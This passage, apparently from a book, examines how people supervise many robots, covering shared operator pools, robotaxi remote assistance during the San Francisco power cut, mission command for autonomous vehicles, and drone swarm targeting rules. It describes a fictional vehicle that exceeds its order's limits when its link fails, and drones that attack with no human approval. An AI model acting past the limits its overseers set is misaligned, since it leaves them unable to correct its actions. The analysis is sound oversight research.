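An organisation with several operators can assign each robot to one operator or put all the robots in a *shared pool*, where any free operator takes the next call. A pool evens out the workload, because no operator sits idle while a colleague's robots wait. But an operator in a pool may know less about the robot and so take longer to understand its situation.

The same queueing model shows how these effects compare for two operators and ten robots.

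| Arrangement | Attention per call | Average wait | Total time out of action per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator has five robots | 15 s | 19 s | 34 s |
| Shared pool | 15 s | 13 s | 28 s |
| Shared pool, with extra time to understand each robot | 18 s | 20 s | 38 s |

Three extra seconds per call are enough to make sharing a pool of robots worse than assigning each operator a fixed set. These operators are busy most of the time, so each extra second also delays the robots further back in the queue. With a lighter workload, the extra time would cause less delay, but pooling would also save less waiting time.

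The main experiments on this question are well over a decade old and used simulated robots. Around 2010, Lewis, Wang and colleagues had pairs of operators search for disaster victims with 24 robots. In some pairs each person directed twelve robots, and in others both could direct all 24. Some pairs set the robots' waypoints by hand, while others had robots that planned their own paths. Automatic path planning improved results, and pairs that shared control of all 24 robots did better than pairs that divided them.

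Some pooled pairs shared every robot, some split the robots between them, and in others one person led and the other assisted. A rule that lets everyone direct every robot therefore doesn't determine who will direct each one in practice.

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports a similar comparison with 48 people in pairs and 24 robots. Pairs who pooled the robots reported a lower workload and talked more, while pairs with fixed assignments steered more by hand. The researchers also tested software that suggested or forced a switch when an operator spent too long on one robot. The software neither helped nor harmed performance overall, though its suggestions shortened average task times for pairs with fixed assignments.

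Both experiments give some support to pools, but only for two people who can easily agree on who does what. With twenty operators in different cities, two could answer the same call, or everyone could leave it to someone else. Kopeikin's method checks for both the overlap and the gap. A lease prevents the overlap but not the gap, because it has no effect unless someone requests it. If the software offers each call to one named operator and passes it on when that person doesn't respond, every call has an owner.

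A robot can need help without calling for it, as when robot 17 blocks aisle six without registering a fault. If each operator is assigned specific robots, one person is responsible for noticing, though they may miss it. If operators share the robots and only answer calls, nobody is responsible for noticing unless the organisation assigns that duty separately.

*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 people and eight real robots, concluded that strict specialisation might not be the best way to divide responsibilities. Some overlap between operators might give them flexibility and increase their trust in one another. A practical compromise is to give every robot a named owner and a named colleague who may take it over when the owner is busy.

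### One commander and more than a hundred robots

The US military research agency DARPA went far beyond these numbers in OFFSET, its programme on offensive swarms, which ended in 2021. In field trials, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated this commander's workload from body sensors. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions.

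This is consistent with the fan-out formula because the commander didn't have to attend to the robots one by one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that the effort of commanding independent robots grows in proportion to their number, but one command to a group spreads the interaction time over all its members. If each command takes 15 seconds, directing 100 robots individually takes 25 minutes, while directing five groups of twenty takes 75 seconds. The software must then work out what each robot should do, which is possible only if the commander can give it a goal instead of a list of steps.

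The trials show that one person can supervise a swarm of this size, at least for a limited time. They don't show that the same person could rescue twenty robots that each get stuck in a different way, because each robot would need separate attention. The ratio of one to a hundred also excludes the people who charge, repair and recover the robots. The supervisor's repeated periods of overload matter even when the mission succeeds, because a new problem might arise during one.

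### Who helps the robotaxis

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, now provide the largest public example of a shared pool. When a car's software is unsure how to proceed, it can send a request to a *remote assistant*, a person who sees the car's surroundings on a screen and responds. Waymo (2026), which runs the service in several US cities, gave figures for 17 February 2026: about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That makes

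3,000/70 ≈ 43 vehicles per assistant

but this is not the number of cars that one person watches. Some of the fleet will be parked or charging. The 70 also include a specialised team that deals with collisions and other serious events.

Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and six other companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo wrote that its software matches each request from a car with a free assistant who has the right certification, and that its assistants do not monitor particular cars. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. The cars resolve most of their questions themselves before anyone answers. Tesla's assistants also connect to a car only when software assigns it to them.

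The exact staffing ratios remain secret. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that they were confidential business information. Its representatives also declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office based on the letters, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the neglect time, so they can't judge whether 43 vehicles per assistant is cautious or reckless. For drones, US regulators have proposed limits on the number per flight coordinator.

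The companies were more open about what their assistants may do.

| Company | What a remote assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice when it requests help |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop safely |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual situations |
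| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, and move the car a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialised team has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

Tesla's assistants can take direct control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo had not used its equivalent tool outside training. Otherwise, the vehicle's software drives, and the companies emphasise that it can reject unsafe advice.

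That protection is incomplete. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, who had no control over the steering or brakes. If a car stops until it receives an answer, the assistant's advice also works as permission to proceed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars responded. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

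*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably confuses stops with cars, since one car can stop several times. A Waymo spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved cars in two cases (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). On these figures, about 96 per cent of the stops ended without roadside staff, tow trucks or first responders moving the car. Even so, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline.

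A small change in demand can produce a large backlog. Suppose 70 assistants each need 20 seconds per request, and so answer 210 a minute between them. They can keep up with 200 requests a minute, but at 260 the backlog grows by 50 every minute, and after twenty minutes 1,000 cars are waiting. A new request then takes nearly five minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented, except the 70, which dates from two months after the power cut. In reality, waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves.

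The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. This is hard to do one request at a time, because in a pool where each request goes to whoever is free, two neighbouring cars may go to assistants who don't know about each other. Someone needs to see the whole situation and have the authority to direct the cars as a group.

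Waymo eventually used such authority when it paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, whose research on drone operators produced the waiting-time formula, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

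An operator of a large fleet can prepare for the next surge by employing more assistants or by reducing how often the cars request help. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, though it would not give the San Francisco supervisors any numbers. It also changed the software so that, during a regional power cut, it can send an instruction to the whole fleet and the cars no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights.

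The software change is probably the stronger remedy for power cuts, because it removes the simultaneous requests, while even a large staff can be too small to handle those from a whole city. But it also removes a human check. Waymo introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It keeps secret how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the checks prevented. The change also helps only with an event that Waymo now expects. A flood or a large wildfire could cause hundreds of cars to send a different request at once.

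Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. It can do this without knowing in advance what will cause a surge in workload. But this works best when the workload rises gradually, because cars already on the road still have to finish their trips or find somewhere safe to stop, and some may need an assistant to do so.

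## What a commander can delegate to machines

One person can direct a hundred robots only by leaving most decisions to the robots' software. Long before they had robots, armies had to decide how much a superior should leave to subordinates, and they have two broad answers. Under *central direction*, the superior decides what each subordinate does and how, and the subordinates report back and wait for the next instruction. Under *mission command*, the superior states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to the subordinates.

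*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces mission command back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command, but members apply it very differently. Most forces combine it with another approach.

### The case for each

The warehouse software directs its robots centrally, which works well on an ordinary night. It can keep forty robots from blocking one another because it has all their routes, and it treats robots in the same situation alike. It logs an order for every movement, so an investigator can trace robot 17's path to particular commands. If the robot had chosen its own path, the log would show the choice but perhaps not the reason for it.

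Directing machines centrally requires a working communication link and somebody at the other end with time to answer. Smoke and heat may break the link in a fire, and the enemy tries to break it in a war. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives the enemy more to attack. A machine given the purpose of its task can carry on without the link and react to a blocked road without waiting for a reply.

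Hepworth and colleagues therefore want to replace "meaningful human control", a common demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean that a person oversees the machine and has enough information and time to intervene, which they think wastes the machine's autonomy. But they accept that control doesn't require steering the machine remotely, so the two ideas are closer than their names suggest. The main disagreement is whether a person must be able to intervene throughout the task. An owner can probably do without this ability for a robot that carries pallets, but critics of autonomous weapons insist on it for weapons.

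### An order to an evacuation vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional story to show how mission command could work with a machine. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Anti-aircraft weapons in the area prevent helicopters from reaching him, so the commander decides to send him to the field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle.

The vehicle's software proposes three routes. The first is fast but crosses open ground, the second runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report back if the risk of detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle repeats the main points of the order, as a soldier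 would, and sets off.

An order of this kind needs at least six parts. The commander's order covers most of them but leaves gaps.

| Part of the order | In the story | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the soldier to surgery | Whether speed should come first if his condition gets worse |
| Area | The partly covered route | How far the vehicle may stray from it |
| Time limit | A report if a detour adds more than 5 per cent | When the vehicle is too late and should try something else |
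| Permitted actions | Choosing its speed and its path around obstacles | Whether it may pass part of the task to another machine |
| Conditions for stopping or asking | High risk of detection, or a long detour | What to do if nobody answers |
| Who may amend the order | The commander, by implication | Who takes over if the commander is killed |

On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down and informs the commander. Slowing down adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only practical detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't arrive because the vehicle is in a dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it, and approves it.

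If the drive normally takes forty minutes, 5 per cent is two minutes and 7 per cent is 2 minutes 48 seconds. Few people would blame the vehicle for the extra 48 seconds, and Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a soldier. But the commander's approval came too late to influence much. The software had already made the decision, and refusing would have meant turning the vehicle round with a wounded man on board.

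The wording caused part of the difficulty. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle should inform the commander and carry on, or that it should wait for an answer. The limit also applies only to detours, and the order doesn't say whether several small ones count together. If each detour added 4 per cent to the expected time, ten of them would make the journey

1.04<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.48

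times as long, or almost half as long again, and the vehicle might never have to report any of them.

The commander could have dealt with the dead zone in one more sentence, allowing the vehicle to add as much as 10 per cent in total if no answer came within a minute. The vehicle would then have had the authority to make the detour.

The firefighter in the warehouse could give her ground robot a complete order in a few lines, provided its software can carry it out:

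- **Goal:** look for people.
- **Area:** aisles one to six.
- **Time limit:** be back at the loading bay in ten minutes.
- **Permitted actions:** drive, and use the camera and lamp, but leave the hose off.
- **Stopping and asking:** stop and call if you detect a person. If the radio has been silent for thirty seconds, come back the way you went in, unless you are next to someone.
- **Amendments:** only the incident commander or I may change this.

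Even this order has a gap, because the way back may be on fire. No list of instructions can cover everything, so under mission command the commander also tells subordinates the purpose. A firefighter who knows that the purpose is to find people doesn't need a rule about knocking on a locked door. The robot's software determines whether it can draw such conclusions, and the owner should test this before anyone relies on it.

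### Trust in one direction

Mission command among people depends on mutual trust. A sergeant who departs from the plan trusts her captain to support her if it goes wrong, and he trusts her to judge when the risk is worth taking. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that mutual trust does not carry over to machines. A commander can gain confidence in a machine through tests and training, but the machine does not trust the commander. They think one-way trust may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

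A sergeant who has stopped trusting her captain's judgement may protect people by questioning a strange order before carrying it out. A robotic vehicle will do this only if engineers have programmed it to check for that kind of strange order.

Soldiers may treat their relationship with a machine as mutual. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar signals. The soldiers might think it has grown fond of him and treat it like the unit's dog. This would be harmless until somebody relied on the vehicle to follow him where those signals were weak.

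Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about other principles. Bunker (2020) gave a mixed verdict on whether machines could share an understanding of the task, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four verdicts to yes, with some qualifications. Their evidence is the evacuation story, which they wrote themselves and in which the machine performs well. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has properly defined it for the machine. Bunker's mixed verdict therefore seems safer for now.

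### Decisions made in advance

A commander who has to write an order under fire will leave things out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing most of the thinking beforehand. She bases her proposal on the *advance care directive*, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an *advance control directive*, people with the proper authority would consult experts and agree what an autonomous system may do in future situations.

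The proposal is meant for three situations in which people can't follow events as they happen. Many machines may be acting at the same time, a machine may act too fast (as when it defends a ship against a missile), or it may act so slowly that nobody can stay attentive (as on a long underwater patrol).

Devitt wants commanders to rehearse these operations in simulation at a speed that suits people. An exchange that lasts half a second would take five minutes if the simulator slowed it down 600 times, which leaves time to discuss each step. The simulator could also compress a thirty-day patrol into an hour by running it 720 times faster. For a swarm, it could run many attempts at full speed and show the commanders how widely the results vary. (The speeds are invented.)

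Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Rehearsal helps commanders foresee those consequences. An officer who has watched a system fail in twenty simulated storms can foresee more than one who has only read the manufacturer's description.

The medical comparison has a weakness. Patients decide about their own bodies, but a commander who signs a directive for a weapon also decides for civilians who have agreed to nothing. Directives can also go out of date, as the lost-link instructions for the Predator near Nogales did, and in a war the enemy will look for situations that the directive handles badly. Each directive should therefore have an expiry date and someone responsible for revising it. Devitt offers a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical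 limits to whoever writes the directives.

The two proposals can be combined. A directive could settle in peacetime how far an evacuation vehicle may exceed its limits when the link fails. The commander on the spot would then only have to choose the route and the priority.

### Five drones and one decision

A swarm has to turn several readings of a scene into one action. In a simple design, each drone's software scores the object in front of its camera between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a target. The drone votes yes if the score reaches a threshold. Another rule determines how many yes votes are enough for the swarm to act, or whose vote counts.

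Suppose five drones film a truck and the threshold is 0.80. Their scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.64, so three vote yes and two vote no. Whether they attack depends on the second rule. To compare possible rules over many trucks, assume each drone votes yes for 90 per cent of military trucks and 10 per cent of civilian ones, and the drones err independently. All figures are invented.

| Rule | This truck | Chance of attacking a military truck | Chance of attacking a civilian truck |
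|---|---|---|---|
| All five must vote yes | No attack | 59% | 0.001% |
| At least three must vote yes | Attack | 99% | 0.9% |
| The lead drone decides | Attack, if the leader is one of the first three | 90% | 10% |

For the middle rule, the chance of attacking a civilian truck is the chance that three, four or five drones are wrong:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

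Lowering the requirement from three votes to two raises this chance more than ninefold, to about 8 per cent. Whoever changes this setting is making a decision about the use of force, perhaps without realising it.

Real drones' errors are correlated, because the drones run the same software and may share data. Suppose 2 per cent of civilian trucks have a shape that fools all five drones. Even under the strictest rule, the drones would then attack about one civilian truck in fifty, rather than the one in 100,000 given in the table. Adding more drones of the same kind would not prevent these attacks.

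*Whose Decision Was It?* (Burak Oktenli, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three patterns in the war in Ukraine and considers where a human can decide in each. In one, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold is met. Early Ukrainian drone teams came close to this, with people explicitly confirming targets. Investigators can trace these confirmations fairly easily. The rule of five votes is similar, but a human decides at the moment of attack only if people confirm the votes.

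In another pattern, the planners expect to lose many drones, and the operation succeeds if enough of the others reach their targets. This is related to the rule of three votes, but it counts arrivals instead of votes. Oktenli warns that no single drone's behaviour shows whether such an operation was lawful. Unless someone confirms the group's choice before it attacks, people decide only the settings and the launch.

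In the remaining pattern, one drone leads and the rest follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. The human decision is easy to identify because someone set the leader's instructions. That person also needs to understand what the followers will do, since they all repeat the leader's errors. In the five-drone example, a person could confirm the leader's target once, before the other drones commit to it.

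The number of drones alone is weak evidence of whether people or machines made the decisions. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 drones on 1 June 2025, each drone reportedly had its own pilot.

Oktenli wants lawyers reviewing a new weapon to examine the rule for combining judgements and to identify where a human judgement occurs in each mode. This is sensible because nobody can add that judgement afterwards. He also wants records of each drone's probabilities, the timing and any disagreement between sensors. But these would show only how the swarm processed its data. If an enemy has gradually distorted the sensor data, the log can look orderly even when the target is wrong.

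### Robots that assign work to people

The vehicle in the evacuation story takes orders from a person, but a machine can also assign tasks. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Matthew Gombolay and colleagues at MIT compared laboratory assembly teams in which a person assigned all the work, the robot assigned part of it, or the robot assigned all of it.

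The robot assigned work more efficiently than people did, and participants preferred to leave the decision to it, perhaps because they cared more about the team running smoothly than about having a say in the schedule. People also tended to give themselves too much of the work when a robot was on the team. In later experiments, however, Gombolay and colleagues found that people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot had more authority over the schedule. This may not matter while the schedule works, but a worker who has to take over when it fails will know less than whoever planned it.

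A preference for robot schedulers may also not extend to dangerous work. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where a machine gave the directions. The cadets were considering a hypothetical war, whereas Gombolay's participants had tried the arrangement and seen that it worked. The difference could be due to the danger, the cadets' lack of experience with the arrangement, or both.

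A team can have different leaders for different decisions. Mavridou and colleagues examine requirements for teamwork from human-led, robot-led and shared perspectives. In the evacuation story, choosing the route is shared, because the vehicle proposes routes and the commander selects one. Driving round a rock is robot-led, and changing the destination should be human-led.

The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues also separates the authority that people and robots exchange during a task from the permanent limits and overrides that engineers build into the system. An order can change who has authority during the task, but it should not be able to remove those limits and overrides. When they tested their categories on 448 further requirements, 412 (about 92 per cent) fitted. They found no case studies that contained ethical requirements, so an army that used the taxonomy as a checklist would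 have to add ethical questions, such as when a vehicle may risk a casualty's life to keep a unit hidden.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets limits on delegation to weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It first issued the directive in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

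The design of such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also requires people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons, or operate them, to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which state when forces may use their weapons (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

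These provisions don't require a person to approve every target. A commander may exercise judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, much as Devitt proposes. The word "appropriate" lets the same rule cover a ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts vehicles for an hour. It also makes violations hard to prove, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances.

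The 2023 directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hasty revision could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule, so it appears to remain current.

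CSIS argues that the definition is too narrow. Software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike can shape an attack even if a person launches the missile, so CSIS wants the rules to treat this software as part of a weapon system.

### Approval without time to judge

An operator may still have the right to approve each attack but not enough time to judge it. Suppose software proposes forty targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. The operator can check twelve an hour and has to reject, postpone or approve the other twenty-eight without checking them. If he approves all forty, the log will show forty human approvals even though he checked only twelve targets.

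There are signs that human control is becoming nominal in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief describes safeguards that keep a human in the decision in name, although there are more targets than any operator can review and the fighting moves faster than people can react. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times there from hours to minutes. She said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person who presses it often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation.

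This evidence makes the problem credible but doesn't measure it. A few minutes may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field but far too little to establish who is in a house. Useful data would include how long operators looked at each proposal, how often they rejected one, and how many planted errors they caught in exercises, but such data may be hard to get. Military Times reports that the US military has a limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians, and that its inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm.

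Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats a US claim to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 operation against Iran, with AI helping to keep up the pace. This averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide, because many teams can work at the same time and planners may have checked some targets weeks earlier.

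Two other reports describe attacks that no person seems to have approved at the time. According to a Ukrainian drone developer, ten Ukrainian drones without a communications link used onboard AI to find and attack targets, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The first report relies on a developer of such drones, and the second on an inference by the opposing side. If both are accurate, people made their last decision about each attack when they launched the drones, or when they loaded instructions before launch.

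Loss of communication favours mission command, but it also prevents a commander from approving a target. An evacuation vehicle that is out of contact may make an unauthorised detour of a few minutes, whereas a weapon can kill the wrong people before the link returns. The limits set in advance on a weapon's area, time and targets must therefore be much narrower.

Even a hurried approval has some value, because an operator may spot a school bus in two seconds. But if commanders know that their operators can't check most of the targets the software proposes, they should have it propose fewer, add people who can check them, or restrict the weapon beforehand to targets that need less checking. Each of these options may mean attacking fewer targets or attacking them later, which is hard to accept for a commander whose own troops are under fire.

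## Several organisations at one scene

Even an army that delegates decisions to machines has a commander whom everyone in it obeys. But at the warehouse fire, the fire service, the police, the owner and the vendor each have their own staff and machines, and none has authority over the others. Emergency services had this problem long before they had robots. In the United States, they handle it with the *Incident Command System*, the part of FEMA's national framework that organises the work at a scene.

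### How agencies share command

An agency that is solely responsible for an incident appoints one incident commander. If several agencies share responsibility, they can form a *unified command*, in which a commander from each agency helps set common objectives and approves a common plan. Each agency keeps its legal authority over its own staff, but one operations chief directs the work, and everyone at the scene still has only one supervisor.

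Suppose the police suspect arson. The fire commander wants the police drone above the roof to look for hot spots, and the police commander wants it above the exits to look for a suspect. In a unified command, they have to settle this before either of them speaks to the pilot. They might agree that the drone watches the roof until every firefighter is out and then moves to the exits. Neither can overrule the other, so the drone may hover without a task until they agree.

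The owner and the vendor can help without sharing command. Organisations that do so send a representative to the *liaison officer*, a member of the incident commander's staff. The vendor's supervisor could act as its representative by telephone if somebody at the scene has his number.

The system also requires common terms, so that a "branch" or a "division" means the same thing to every agency. Aircraft crews need common terms too. The *Interagency Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations Guide*, from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which sets standards for US wildfire agencies, gives drones a standard form of call sign. Other pilots can tell from it that the aircraft is unmanned, whether it has fixed wings or rotors, and what its type and number are. The call sign matters because most of the small drones in the guide carry no transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's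 position to others.

### A place for drones and ground robots

At a large incident, an *air operations branch* coordinates helicopters, aeroplanes and drones. NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Manager* describes a person who supervises the drone crew and is the "conduit" between it and the incident's managers. This person may report to a drone module leader, the director of the air operations branch, the incident commander or another assigned supervisor, so the drone crew's place in the hierarchy can change with the size of the fire.

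A drone can collide with a helicopter, and it also carries a camera that many people want to use. Carter's proposal, as summarised by Risk and Resilience Hub, would put drones under the air operations branch in large incidents and under a situation unit, which collects information, in small ones. The version on HSToday lets emergency services decide how large an incident must be to need an air operations branch. Until they decide, nobody at a medium-sized fire may know which of the two a drone crew belongs to.

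This is less of a problem when one supervisor decides where the drone flies and another person handles what it records. Wildfire agencies already have a position for the latter, the drone data specialist, and NWCG (2025) published national standards for it.

A ground robot is easier to place in the command hierarchy because it usually works with one crew. The firefighter who drives the robot reports to her crew leader, and the robot goes wherever the crew's task requires. If another agency, such as the police, asks her to inspect a suspicious package, she should refer them to her crew leader. Otherwise she would have two supervisors, and the crew would lose its camera without knowing why.

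### A request for drone video

The firefighter in aisle six feels heat from above and wants to know whether the roof is about to fail. The police drone could help, but her question has to pass through two organisations to reach the pilot.

| Step | Where the request can stall |
|---|---|
| The firefighter asks her crew leader by radio | The channel is busy |
| The crew leader asks the incident commander | The commander is dealing with the evacuation |
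| The commander asks the police sergeant | The police use another channel, and the sergeant isn't at the command post |
| The sergeant gives the task to the pilot | The drone is changing batteries or following someone |
| The pilot and the camera operator look for the spot | From above, nobody can tell which part of the roof covers aisle six |
| The pilot reports a bright patch | The video stays on the controller, so the commander gets only a description |
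| The commander decides what it means | Nobody has told the pilot that a crew is underneath, so the report doesn't sound urgent |
| The crew leader passes the answer to the firefighter | Everyone assumes that someone else has told her |

The question takes four messages to reach the pilot, and the answer may take four more. If each message takes an illustrative 15 seconds, including the wait for a free channel, the messages alone take two minutes, and the roof may look different by then.

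Sukh Bhela, a California police sergeant who has flown drones, supervised a drone team and commanded incidents, describes the same problem in an article for Police1. He writes that on most scenes the video never leaves the pilot's controller. The pilot describes it to the commander, who repeats a version to the arrest team, and someone then briefs later arrivals on that version, so they act on a description that has been passed on three times.

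Bhela proposes sending the video to the command post and naming one person there as the "watcher". The pilot reports what the camera shows, and the watcher, who knows where the crews are and what the commander plans, works out what it means. In the warehouse, the pilot would report a bright patch near the third skylight, and the watcher would tell the commander that it is above the crew in aisle six. Without a named watcher, five people looking at the same screen may each expect another to mention a change.

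He doesn't want the commander to be the one watching the video feed. He once saw a commander stare at one for three minutes while a question about staging and a gap in the perimeter went unanswered. Like the officers circling above the company commander in Vietnam, this commander saw one part of the action very well but neglected the rest of the job.

Bhela says that his plan costs nothing, but it takes the watcher away from other work, which will matter on a small night shift. His evidence is his own experience, and he gives no measurements of how long requests take with and without a watcher. Still, the plan removes several steps from the table without weakening the chain of command. The crew leader can ask the watcher questions directly, because the rule of one supervisor per person applies to orders, not to information, and the sergeant still decides where the drone flies.

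### Robotaxis at emergencies

The police drone belongs to an agency with people at the scene, but a robotaxi's remote staff work for a company outside the incident command and may be in another state or country. Firefighters therefore have to get the car's driving software to respond to them, or find a person who can direct the car.

According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with a state regulator, firefighters who need to move a driverless car first walk up to it and try hand signals. If these don't work, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's employee can't move the car remotely, the company may release control to the firefighters, who then drive it away. This transfers control between organisations during an emergency, and it occupies firefighters whom the incident commander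 had sent to do something else.

The problem predates the power cut of December 2025. According to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the city's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars by early August of that year. Cars had blocked fire station entrances and routes to emergencies, intruded on firefighting operations, and touched or nearly touched people and equipment.

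The fire department's dispatch records for the day of the power cut list three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way. One car blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to let other crews in. Another stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive, and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

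The remaining incident, a fire near Grant Avenue, shows in more detail how an order can fail to reach a car.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters; robotaxi companies receive a message to avoid the area |
| 5:36 | The first crew arrives |
| 5:37 | The companies receive a second message |
| 5:43 | A Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue and holding up another crew; dispatchers call the company's hotline |
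| 5:45 | A dispatcher reports being on hold |
| 5:53 | The dispatcher is still on hold |

The city sent its message for this situation twice. Eleven minutes after the first, a car was nevertheless blocking the street, and the only way to get it moved was to wait on the telephone. SFMTA doesn't say when the blocked crew got through, or whether the fire did more damage as a result.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders, according to SFCTA. On average, the calls came about every ten minutes and took about five minutes each, so a few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. The cars would still have been hard to free, but the dispatchers would have known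 whether to wait or to send a crew by another route.

In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo himself. He had already had to do this on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. A mayor can get a result by phoning a company, but he can't do it for every blocked street, and he would struggle if several companies' cars were in the way.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says that staff were too busy to record everything. The city wants stricter rules and more data from the companies, so it has a reason to stress the disruption. Nobody appears to have counted how often human drivers blocked fire engines that evening, so the figures can't show whether robotaxis were worse per car. They do show that an obstruction lasts longer when the car has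 no driver who can be told to move it.

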